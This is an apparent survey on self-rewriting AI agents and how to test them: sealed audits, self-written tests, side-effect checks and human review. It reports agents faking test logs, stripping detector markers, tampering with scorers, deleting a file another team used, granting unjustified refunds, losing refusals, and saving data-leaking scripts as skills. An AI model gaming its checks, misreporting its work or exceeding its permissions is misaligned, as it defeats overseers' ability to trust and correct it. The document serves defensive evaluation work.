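- SEAL with scores: the agent also learns the audit scores after a rejection.

The table gives the average real score of three runs. The number after ± is half the difference between the best and the worst run.

| Model | No protection | Stricter tests | Baseline check | Own tests with rollback | SEAL | SEAL with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
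| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

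All six models scored higher with SEAL than without protection, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if each comparison were a coin toss. The average rose from 9.1 to 21.5. The size of the gain for any one model is far less certain. Doubao's best and worst runs with SEAL were 52 points apart. For DeepSeek, MiniMax and Doubao, the spreads imply that the worst run with SEAL scored lower than the best run without protection. Only Gemini's results are clear-cut, since every run with SEAL scored higher than every run without protection.

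Stricter tests and the baseline check both left four of the six models worse off than no protection did. An agent can make its tests stricter and still test the wrong thing, and a policy can beat a trivial baseline while being much worse than the incumbent.

Revealing the audit scores made no difference for DeepSeek. Gemini, MiniMax and Kimi did slightly worse, by amounts well within the spread between runs. GPT-5.5 fell from 15.2 to 8.3 and Doubao from 35.1 to 12.7, although Doubao's runs varied so much that its drop could be due to chance. The evidence for hiding the scores is therefore modest, but hiding them takes almost no effort.

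These conditions did not all give the agent the same number of proposals, but Guo and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with four models in which they did. The average real score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests were used to accept or reject proposals, with rollback, and 15.4 with SEAL. The best policy found during a run was about equally good in all three conditions, so the higher scores came from keeping good policies rather than finding better ones.

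This result weakens the case for an outside audit. Most of the benefit came from simply rejecting some rewrites, even when the agent relied on its own evidence, and for DeepSeek the agent's own tests did marginally better than SEAL. But in the larger experiment, the agent's own tests with rollback did no better on average than no protection. Because the two results differ and there were so few runs, it is unclear how much a sealed audit adds to a simple rollback.

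On three other games, SEAL improved the final score in 9 of 12 comparisons, left it unchanged in 2 and lowered it slightly in 1. GPT-5.5's score on Space Invaders rose from 272 to 640, still well below the human reference. An audit cannot preserve an ability the agent never found, so DeepSeek and MiniMax lost every point in Pong with or without SEAL.

Because an audit is only a sample, it can also approve a worse version. In a longer DeepSeek run, SEAL accepted a second version because the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2, but the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates. Those rejections look right, since the candidates scored only 5.7 to 8.0 on the audit, but the agent kept the weaker of its two accepted versions.

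### The limit on evidence the agent can see

Would a cleverer rule get more out of the agent's own tests? Guo and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that uses only evidence visible to the agent. Such a rule can make two kinds of mistake: it can reject a harmless candidate, with probability α, or accept a harmful one, with probability β. The limit is

α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV (total variation distance) measures how different the visible evidence looks for harmless and harmful candidates. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both cases and 1 if it never overlaps.

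If TV is 0.2, for example, the two error rates must add up to at least 80%. A rule that accepts only 10% of harmful candidates must therefore reject at least 70% of harmless ones. Reducing both error rates requires different evidence.

The bound does not determine how large TV is in practice. The researchers stress that an agent's own evidence is not always worthless. In the experiment with equal numbers of proposals, using the agent's own tests with rollback succeeded, which suggests that those tests contained some useful information. An outside test helps only if harmful and harmless candidates score differently on it.

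### The case for self-written tests

A sealed audit can be impractical because somebody has to build it. A new Atari game needs only a new random seed, but a hidden test for a financial report needs an expert who knows the right answer. The agent also can't tell from a "reject" verdict what to fix.

In *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes tests that change along with the skill. One session writes the skill and attempts the task. A separate session, the verifier, receives the task, the input files and the output, but not the skill or the first session's reasoning. The verifier writes checks for the output and explains every failure. Its checks stay fixed while the first session repairs the skill.

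Once the output passes every check, the system runs the skill again in a fresh environment and applies the benchmark's real test. The system gives both sessions at most a pass or fail result. If the skill fails, the verifier has to write harder checks without details of the failure. The system can use the real test up to five times per task.

On 85 professional tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 30.6% without skills, 53.5% with human-written skills and 71.1% with skills from CoEvoSkills. An agent that drafted, tested and revised skills without any outside test reached only 34.1%, though it may not have had the same background documents. Those documents alone raised the score to 42.4%.

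Self-written tests were very useful for repairs. Without the verifier, the agent had only the pass or fail result from the real test and solved 41.1% of the tasks, no more than with the documents alone. The verifier therefore added about 30 points, although the reduced versions had only one run each.

The verifier was much less reliable at judging outputs. The system used the real test an average of 2.4 times per task, each time after the verifier had approved the output. That makes about 204 approvals across the 85 tasks. At most 75 were right, because 10 tasks never passed, so nearly two thirds of the approvals were wrong.

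The verifier was first too lenient and then too strict on one task, which was to find a planet's orbital period from measurements of a star's brightness. It approved a period within 1% of its own estimate, but the real test required five correct decimal places. Later, it rejected a better answer because it differed by 0.00002 days from the verifier's own, less accurate calculation.

The verifier worked in a separate session and could not see the skill, and the session that wrote the skill could not edit the checks. These restrictions made it harder to tailor the checks to the skill, but both sessions used the same model and could share its misunderstandings. Only the real test could catch a mistake they had in common. Zhang, Fan and colleagues did not try the full system without the real test, which they describe as necessary. Their results therefore don't support relying on self-written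 tests when no real ones exist.

The comparison with human-written skills is also less impressive because the system had feedback that the human writers did not. It developed each skill for one task, with up to five attempts at that task's real test, and the final score comes from the same 85 tasks. The system's skills also raised the scores of six other models by 35 to 44 points, but on the same tasks.

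Both CoEvoSkills and SEAL use the agent's own tests to guide repairs and a hidden test to judge the result. CoEvoSkills also reduces how often the hidden test is run. About 40% of all attempts went back for more work without it, so a team with few graded tasks could use the agent's own tests as a first filter.

### Tampering with the evidence

Hiding the test tasks is not enough if the agent can change what the grader reads. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes agents that made up tool results in a system Sakana AI helped build. One agent wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. It later read the log and took it as proof that the code worked.

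The researchers then made honesty about tool use the goal. They added markers that let a detector recognise made-up results and asked the system to improve its score on that detector. Many of the new variants addressed the problem. Others removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and one got a perfect score that way. The researchers noticed the removals because the system keeps a record of every change.

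In their paper on the system, Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a design in which one part of the system can evaluate and halt the rest, and the agent cannot modify that part. For agents that edit skills, the harness should therefore record tool calls where the agent cannot write, and the grader should ignore the agent's account of what it did.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, achieving the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space, deleted a large file that another team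 was still using.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, while Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that a model rewarded in training for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the task.

Even the lowest rate matters in a loop that makes many attempts. If an agent has 100 similar opportunities and cheats 0.8% of the time, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. If a shortcut raises the score, the acceptance rule may keep it in the skill.

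Gray Swan's test does not cover agents that rewrite their own skills or tests, so its rates are only a rough guide to which models need closer watching when they do. Even a model that never cheats would need to be checked with tests it didn't write, because it can make the same mistakes in its own tests as in its work.

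## Experiments on side effects, above all on safety

A sealed audit stops an agent from inflating its own score, but the score still covers only what its designers chose to measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic study of what else can change when agents improve themselves. They call self-improvement misevolution when it takes an unintended direction and leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour, even without an attack on the agent.

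### Fewer refusals and more refunds

In one experiment, a coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it to write malicious code, first without these strategies and then with them in the prompt. The refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that led to harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the model's weights were the same in both tests. With the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded in a quarter of cases, so the drop in refusals somewhat overstates the increase in harm.

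Even a change that looks innocent can make an agent less safe. In another experiment, an optimiser rearranged the steps of a coding agent to improve its results on programming problems. In the winning design, the agent wrote three answers and picked one. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the agent tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous.

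Other agents learned to please customers at the business's expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each paired a new request with a history of past actions and their ratings. In more than 60% of cases, leading models repeated what had earned good ratings before, even though it harmed the user or the business. They never did this without the histories. One medical agent responded to a user who had been shot by only offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the 60% measures how easily a misleading pattern can influence a model, not how often such patterns occur.

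An agent can also pick up such a pattern during its own work. In a simulation of 100 customer service rounds, the agent behaved well until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. This was a single simulation with ten test questions at each checkpoint, but it suggests that one bad lesson can be enough to make an agent's behavior much worse.

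The remedies helped only partly. When the prompt described memories as references rather than rules, harmful choices in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

### Why harmless work can make an agent less safe

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether lessons from harmless tasks alone can cause this decline. Seven models saved lessons from ordinary web and household tasks and then received harmful requests from three safety benchmarks. In all 21 comparisons, the models carried out more of the harmful requests than before. On one set of browser tasks, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models are about a year old or older, so the rates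 may not apply to current ones.

To check whether the longer prompt was the cause, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser requests with the lessons and 38% with the extra instructions. For all five models tested, the extra instructions changed the rate by about three points or less, so the content of the lessons was responsible.

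Zhao and colleagues explain that lessons from completed tasks teach an agent how to act, but not when to stop. They read the cases in which an agent had switched from a safe response to an unsafe one, and most fit this explanation. In up to 39% of them, however, the lessons had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, which made it able to finish tasks it had previously failed for technical reasons, but no more willing to attempt them. A safety test should therefore count refusals and completed harmful tasks separately.

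Saving examples of refusals as well reduced the harm, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often.

### How unsafe procedures outlive the request

An agent that carries out a malicious request may do harm only once, but if it saves the procedure as a skill, the harm can recur in later tasks. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local settings to an outside address and save it as the standard convention. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts, and the agent includes the one that leaks the settings.

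To measure this, the researchers ran 525 tasks in 25 episodes. Each episode alternated malicious tasks with related harmless ones and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library survived between tasks, so any difference from an agent without saved skills had to come from the library. They tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with each of five methods for writing skills, and also tested Hermes with its built-in method, for a total of 21 combinations.

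The harm has to pass three points, and a safeguard could catch it at each of them:

1. Writing: the agent saves an unsafe procedure as a skill. This happened in all 21 combinations.
2. Retrieval: a later task loads the unsafe skill. This happened in 19.
3. Execution: the agent causes harm during a harmless task in the new session. This happened in 15 combinations, or 14 according to a second judge model.

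Measuring only useful work would have hidden the problem. Completion of harmless tasks rose in 15 combinations and completion of malicious tasks rose in 17, compared with agents that saved nothing. Harm carried over into the new session in 15 combinations, and in 12 of those the agent also did more useful work there.

The methods failed for different reasons. EvoSkill learned from malicious tasks only when the agent had not completed them, so it treated refusals as faults to repair. It caused harm in 25 to 31% of new-session tasks on every agent. AutoSkill learned from all tasks regardless of the outcome and caused harm in 15 to 29%, so harm can carry over even without a score that rewards it. SkillOpt's score did reward harm in this experiment, and three of the four agents completed more malicious tasks. But according to the main judge, SkillOpt carried no harm into the new session on any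 of them.

When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is consistent with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who measured how agents respond to harmful requests. Harmless experience can make an agent more likely to comply with such requests, but it seldom makes the agent do harm without being asked.

A few malicious tasks may be enough to increase harm. In two combinations, average harm rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The size of the increase is uncertain because the 16.0% is hard to explain, given that agents without saved skills caused almost no harm in the main experiment. Attackers may not need to submit tasks of their own. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) showed that manipulated feedback can also corrupt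 prompt optimisers.

All four agents used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, which completed 44 to 65% of the malicious tasks even without saved skills. A model that refuses more often would have fewer harmful successes to save.

A person who reads the skills may not notice the unsafe steps. A judge model rated how legitimate these steps looked, from 1 (blatant) to 5 (fully disguised as ordinary practice, such as a backup). A rating of 4 meant that only a reviewer focused on security would be suspicious. The average rating was 3.75 or higher in 17 of the 21 combinations. Because a model gave the ratings, they are only indirect evidence of what human reviewers would miss.

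### SafeEvolve, step by step

Mao and colleagues propose a remedy called SafeEvolve, which works with any of these skill-writing methods. SafeEvolve acts both when an agent writes a skill and when the agent uses one.

1. The usual method proposes a new or revised skill.
2. A critic model reads the proposal and the skill's history, assigns a risk between 0 and 1, and marks unsafe passages.
3. A second model may delete those passages or narrow a rule that is too general. It may not add anything, not even a safety warning.
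4. The critic reads the result. The edited skill replaces the proposal only if it still loads and has a lower risk. After two failed attempts, the original proposal enters the library with the critic's findings attached.
5. When a later task needs a skill, the system ranks the available ones by usefulness and risk.
6. If the task ends in harm, every skill that the agent retrieved for it receives a mark. The system retires a skill after two marks, or if its risk reaches 0.6. It also retires skills that turn out not to be useful.

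SafeEvolve does not block an unsafe skill at the start. If editing fails, it relies on the ranking and on later evidence of harm, so a skill can do harm twice before the system removes it, which may be tolerable for a bad file name but not for a leaked password.

The researchers tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw with AutoSkill and EvoSkill. They compared it with two existing security tools, SecureClaw and ClawKeeper, and with a version that managed skills similarly but had data only on their usefulness. The table gives the results for the new session, as a percentage of 150 tasks.

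| Safeguard | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm | Useful work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Usefulness only | 30.7 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| SecureClaw | 24.7 | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3 | 7.3 | 59.3 |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7 | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3 | 5.3 | 52.0 |

SafeEvolve reduced harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, but useful work in the new session fell by 12.7 points. The SafeEvolve-UP variant recovered most of this loss. It tells the editing model to preserve the harmless steps, and it tries each edited skill on a small set of harmless tasks. If the edit lowers performance too much, the variant puts the original skill in a reversible quarantine. It also retires skills in stages, so that one bad result doesn't remove a useful skill.

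SecureClaw did nearly as well as SafeEvolve on harm, differing by one task in 150, and its agents completed far more useful work. It also did slightly better than SafeEvolve-UP on both measures. However, SafeEvolve leaves fewer unsafe skills in use, which might matter more in runs longer than three tasks. The version that used only usefulness eliminated harm with EvoSkill, but with AutoSkill harm rose slightly, from 14.7% to 16.0%, so a team cannot rely on usefulness alone to filter out unsafe skills.

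Most of the loss in useful work seems to come from retiring skills for safety reasons. With this switched off, useful work rose from 40.7% to 60.7%, while harm rose only from 4.0% to 5.3%, or by two tasks. Deleting the unsafe passages may therefore be a better first response than discarding the whole skill. SafeEvolve did not make the agent much more likely to refuse malicious tasks, as it still completed 66% of them, compared with 70% before.

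### Cost, length, privacy and misapplied skills

Most studies of other side effects examine skills that people wrote, but the same problems could arise with skills that agents rewrite themselves. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour on 49 software tasks with and without a skill for each task. The average pass rate rose by only 0.3 points, and it did not change on 45 of the tasks. But the agent used 1.91 times as many tokens on average with the skills, mainly because token use rose sharply on a few tasks (the median was 1.09 times).

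The agent's actions also changed. The researchers found 696 differences, and their automatic rules matched these to 522 instances of five patterns, such as copying a version number from the skill into a project where it did not fit. In 112 cases, the agent wrote to a file that it had not written to without the skill. Many of these were configuration files, documents or tests that nobody had requested. The researchers ran each condition only once, so some of the differences would probably have occurred anyway.

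In *Signal or Noise?* (2026), skills for web development lowered the average pass rates of four models by 1.3 to 4.2 points. Token use rose by 72 to 91% for three of the models and by 394% for the fourth. The 394% figure is inflated because that model's runs without skills often failed early. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), evolved skills reduced token use on one monitoring task by 62% for Claude and 16% for Hermes compared with handcrafted skills.

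Skills can waste time and tokens by making agents do unnecessary work, as well as by being long. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 182 cases in which an agent solved a task with a skill but took much more time or many more tokens than in a comparison run. The skill's text was the main cause in 43 cases. In 114, the skill led the agent to do too much, most often by repeating tests and checks. Some tasks need these checks, so removing them all would be a mistake. The researchers advise adapting the amount of checking to the size and uncertainty of the task.

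A skill's length can still be an early warning of declining performance because, according to *SkillEvoReg* (2026), a skill can accumulate narrow rules and exceptions for some time before its average performance falls.

Skills can also preserve private information. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026) studied skills written from a person's records to imitate that person. The skills that GPT-5.4 wrote covered 55 to 66% of the private and identifying information that the benchmark measures, and about 90% of the information on communication style. A skill for processing invoices should contain much less, but it could still include a customer's name or account number from an example. Shao and colleagues describe a related failure, in which an agent wrote a tool to remove personal data from customer records and later reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that can help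 to identify patients.

That tool did what it was written for, but on the wrong kind of data, and skills can fail in the same way. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, a PDF skill that had evolved for one professional role improved results in that role but worsened them in another. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) found no clear effect for 92 of 98 software skills, but a broad skill on asynchronous programming lowered the pass rate on narrow tasks from 83.2% to 66.2%. *SkillsBench* (2026) recommends that every skill state where it applies, because a general recipe can displace a better approach the agent would have found on its own.

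But clear limits on when to use a skill will not prevent most failures. Of the 125 failed tasks that Dong and colleagues traced to skills, only two involved a skill that plainly did not apply. In 86, the skill was relevant, but the agent did a required part of the task wrongly, left it out or never finished. In one case, the agent calculated net exports as a fraction of GDP when the task asked for a percentage. Testing a skill on tasks that closely resemble its intended use is therefore at least as important as testing it on unrelated ones.

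### A side-effect check

A side-effect check compares an agent's behaviour with and without a proposed change, on tasks the change should not affect and on tasks where mistakes are serious. A regression limit counts only the tasks the agent no longer solves. A side-effect check also compares what the agent did and what it had access to, because an agent can solve a task and still send a file to the wrong person.

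| Tasks to include | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Unrelated work | The agent uses the skill anyway, creates extra files or costs more |
| Tasks that resemble the skill's purpose but differ in an important detail | The agent follows the skill instead of the request |
| Harmful requests | Fewer refusals, or more completed harm |
| Legitimate requests that sound risky | More refusals |
| Payments, deletions and private data | New recipients, wider access or missing confirmations |
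| Conflicts between a customer's wishes and company rules | Unjustified refunds or false reassurance |

NVIDIA's negative test cases cover part of this list. A team could run the check as follows:

1. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks in a test environment, with the same model, tools, permissions and starting files. Start a new session for every task so that only the saved text can carry anything over.
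2. Repeat each task several times, and compare the incumbent's runs with one another. This shows how much behaviour varies without any change, which Zhou and colleagues could not determine.
3. Keep a log that the agent cannot edit. It should include files, commands, outside addresses, permissions, messages, refusals, questions to the user, time and tokens, as well as which skills the agent loaded.
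4. Compare the logs as well as the results. Reject the candidate if it causes clear harm, such as sending a password to a new address. Send other new kinds of access to a person for review. Dong and colleagues' definition of a cost problem is a useful threshold for review: time and tokens both increase, and at least one of them more than doubles.
5. Search the text itself for private data and unsafe instructions. Keep a record of which source data went into each skill. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes a system, Zep Agent Skills, that scans new skills for data from individual cases and removes a skill from search if someone deletes its source.
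6. Occasionally compare the candidate with the original version too, because small changes add up.

This check could have caught SkillOpt's rule to write computed values instead of formulas. In a task that requires a working formula, the log would show that the agent wrote a fixed number.

The full check is expensive, so a team should run it only on candidates that have passed the validation test. The check should include more of the sensitive tasks for agents that can spend money, delete data or contact people.

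### What such a check cannot cover

Rare harm is likely to escape it. If an agent causes no harm in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

at 95% confidence. A hundred clean runs therefore leave room for a rate of about 3%, and ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000. SkillOpt's clean record in *Practice Makes Unsafe* comes from 75 new-session tasks per agent, so it is compatible with a rate of up to 3.9%. The real uncertainty is greater because groups of three tasks shared the same library.

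Automatic comparisons can also miss visible harm. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, a skill ended with an instruction to commit and document the work. The agent stopped after that step and skipped the checks it had run when it didn't have the skill, and its pass rate fell from 100% to 80%. None of the five pattern detectors flagged the problem, because none was written to detect stopping too early. Judge models make mistakes too. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, the main judge missed 18 harmful runs and wrongly flagged 12 harmless ones in a sample of 450 that people had also labelled.

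A test result applies only to the model and harness tested. In *Skill Transfer* (2026), a skill written for a stronger model lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on spreadsheet tasks from 48.0 to 39.5. A team should repeat the test after changing the model, the tools or the permissions. It should also keep the sensitive tasks hidden from the rewriting loop, as in a sealed audit.

Some side effects develop only after a rewrite has been approved. A customer may learn that complaining leads to refunds, or staff may stop checking an agent's work because it has been reliable for months. Tests with simulated users will usually miss such reactions. Whether a change in behaviour is acceptable also depends on the company, so even a complete log would not be enough to decide it. If an agent starts asking for confirmation before every payment, one company may welcome the caution while another finds the agent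 useless.

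## Studies with human judges: what people reject that tests accept, and what they miss

When a change in an agent's behaviour helps some people and hurts others, someone has to decide whether to accept it. Most of the evidence on how such decisions differ from test results comes from software, where automated tests check whether proposed code works and maintainers then decide whether to merge it into the project.

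### Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would not merge

*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time. It could not see the tests, which came from the developers who had originally solved the tasks. The researchers then read 15 of the agent's solutions and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

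| Problem | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Problems outside the core function were about as common in solutions that passed the tests as in those that failed. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a solution that had passed, a third of the time a maintainer took to do the whole task. That figure comes from rough guesses about four solutions, made by people who did not maintain the projects.

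In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to check whether a patch fixes a real bug. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them.

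METR corrected for this strictness by dividing the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. The maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate after the correction, compared with 35 points before it. METR's figures imply that maintainers would merge a little under 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches.

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The true figure could plausibly be between 54% and 81%. That would put the corrected difference between about 17 and 30 points, so the difference is real but its size is not well established.

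Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the bug, even though they had passed the tests. Tests can also reject valid patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests from human projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. In a small sample, METR found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for 1 of 27 issues.

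METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompting might have solved many of the problems. A skill could easily include instructions to add documentation and follow a project's style. But a loop that scores only test results does not reward the optimiser model for writing those instructions, and might even drop them to save space.

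### Newer models and stricter standards

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, covers newer models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 projects turned their own standards for merging code into 150 tasks. Some criteria are blockers, which rule out faults that a maintainer would never let through, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero.

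In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Claude Fable 5 came out the same month and scored 29.3% on the hardest tasks, according to Republic World's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Challenges GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Models are getting better at meeting maintainers' standards. The low scores also reflect how hard the tasks are, so they can't be compared with METR's acceptance rates.

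In one task, a maintainer could see a flaw that a test of the output wouldn't detect. The task was to write a single function to print every warning in a program. Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The output looks the same today, but if someone later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

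### Research that experts rejected

Tests are even less useful when a task has no single right answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

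The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers objected to their reasoning. One agent had tried a few ways to detect a change in a model's data, seen them fail, and concluded that no such method would work. The other had tested its ideas on traits that looked hand-picked.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. With only two papers, the study can't show how often agents fail at research, but it does show that working experiments can still fall far short of a result experts would accept. Both papers also exceeded the conference's length limit, which a simple script would have caught without an expert.

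### How an agent used its skills

A test result also leaves out how the agent reached its answer. It may have opened the wrong skill, run into trouble and succeeded by trial and error. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, therefore grade the use of skills separately from the result. They put the right skills for each task among five others, three of which looked similar but did not apply, and scored four aspects of each run:

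- Selection measures how well the skills the agent opened (S) match the right ones (G), using the formula 2|S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|). If an agent needs one skill and opens it along with a wrong one, it scores 2/3.
- Following is the share of key steps the agent completed, weighted by importance. A step counts only if the log contains evidence of it, so the agent gets no credit for claiming to have done it.
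- Composition measures whether the agent took dependent steps in the right order and passed on the intermediate results.
- Reflection measures whether it made the expected checks before submitting its work.

When the extra skills were present, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell only from 72% to 70%, but its selection score fell from 98% to 78%. The success rate alone would not have shown that the agent had become much worse at finding the right skill.

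Zhu and colleagues also tested whether improper skill use matters when the agent succeeds anyway. They trained two small Qwen models on successful runs by other agents. Training on every run that passed changed the smaller model's success rate from 8% to 6% and the larger one's from 14% to 18%. Training only on passing runs that also used the skills properly raised the rates to 24% and 32%. The percentages suggest about 50 test attempts, so the larger model's difference between 18% and 32% is about seven attempts. The experiment changed the models' weights, but a loop that writes skills from successful runs could also copy improper skill use from them.

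However, a process score can penalise a better method. The reference steps come from people, so an agent that finds a shorter correct route will score badly on following them. *MedSkill-E²* (2026), a system for medical agents, records how often agents open a skill and whether they follow it, but uses neither measure to decide whether to accept the skill. Like SkillOpt, it requires only a strictly higher average score, which it calculates over three attempts per task. This rule does not penalise good shortcuts, but it will also accept a skill that succeeds for the wrong reasons. A low process score is probably most useful as a signal that a person should read the run.

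### How well people catch bad changes

People see faults that tests miss, but their judgments are inconsistent. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged. Many of these disagreements were about details, since the maintainers rated about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. Peer review is no more consistent. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

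When most proposals are good, inconsistent reviewers can reject more good edits than bad ones. Suppose 80 of 100 proposed edits are good, and reviewers reject 32% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. They would reject about 26 good edits and 18 bad ones. This matters little in code review, where the author can fix the patch and resubmit it, but a loop that discards rejected candidates may lose the improvement.

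Careful review is also slow. Expert grading in the study by Kirgis and colleagues took days, which is one reason they covered only two papers. In *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, a study of security flaws in code from chatbot conversations, the need for experts to check code by hand was the main limit on how many files the researchers could analyse.

Reviewers with less time may rely too much on the system they are supposed to check. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, describes this automation bias. People who receive a recommendation from an automated system accept more wrong suggestions and overlook more problems that the system failed to deal with. Overlooked problems are a particular danger with skills. A reviewer may notice an instruction to skip the confirmation before a payment, but may miss that a skill never mentions confirmation, because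 no line looks suspicious.

People who doubt AI-generated code do not always check it. SRLabs' *AI verification bottleneck* cites a 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software. In the survey, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. According to the trade publication LeadDev, bugs in AI-written code are harder to spot because the code looks polished. The unsafe skills in *Practice Makes Unsafe* would also be hard to spot, because most of them resembled ordinary working practice.

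People are less likely to review changes well when the changes are large or frequent. Osmani describes how the maintainers of the OCaml programming language rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated change because nobody had the capacity to review it, though the code was not necessarily bad. A skill edit is far shorter, but a nightly loop could produce a new one every day. A reviewer who has approved 30 harmless edits in a row is unlikely to read the next one as closely as the first.

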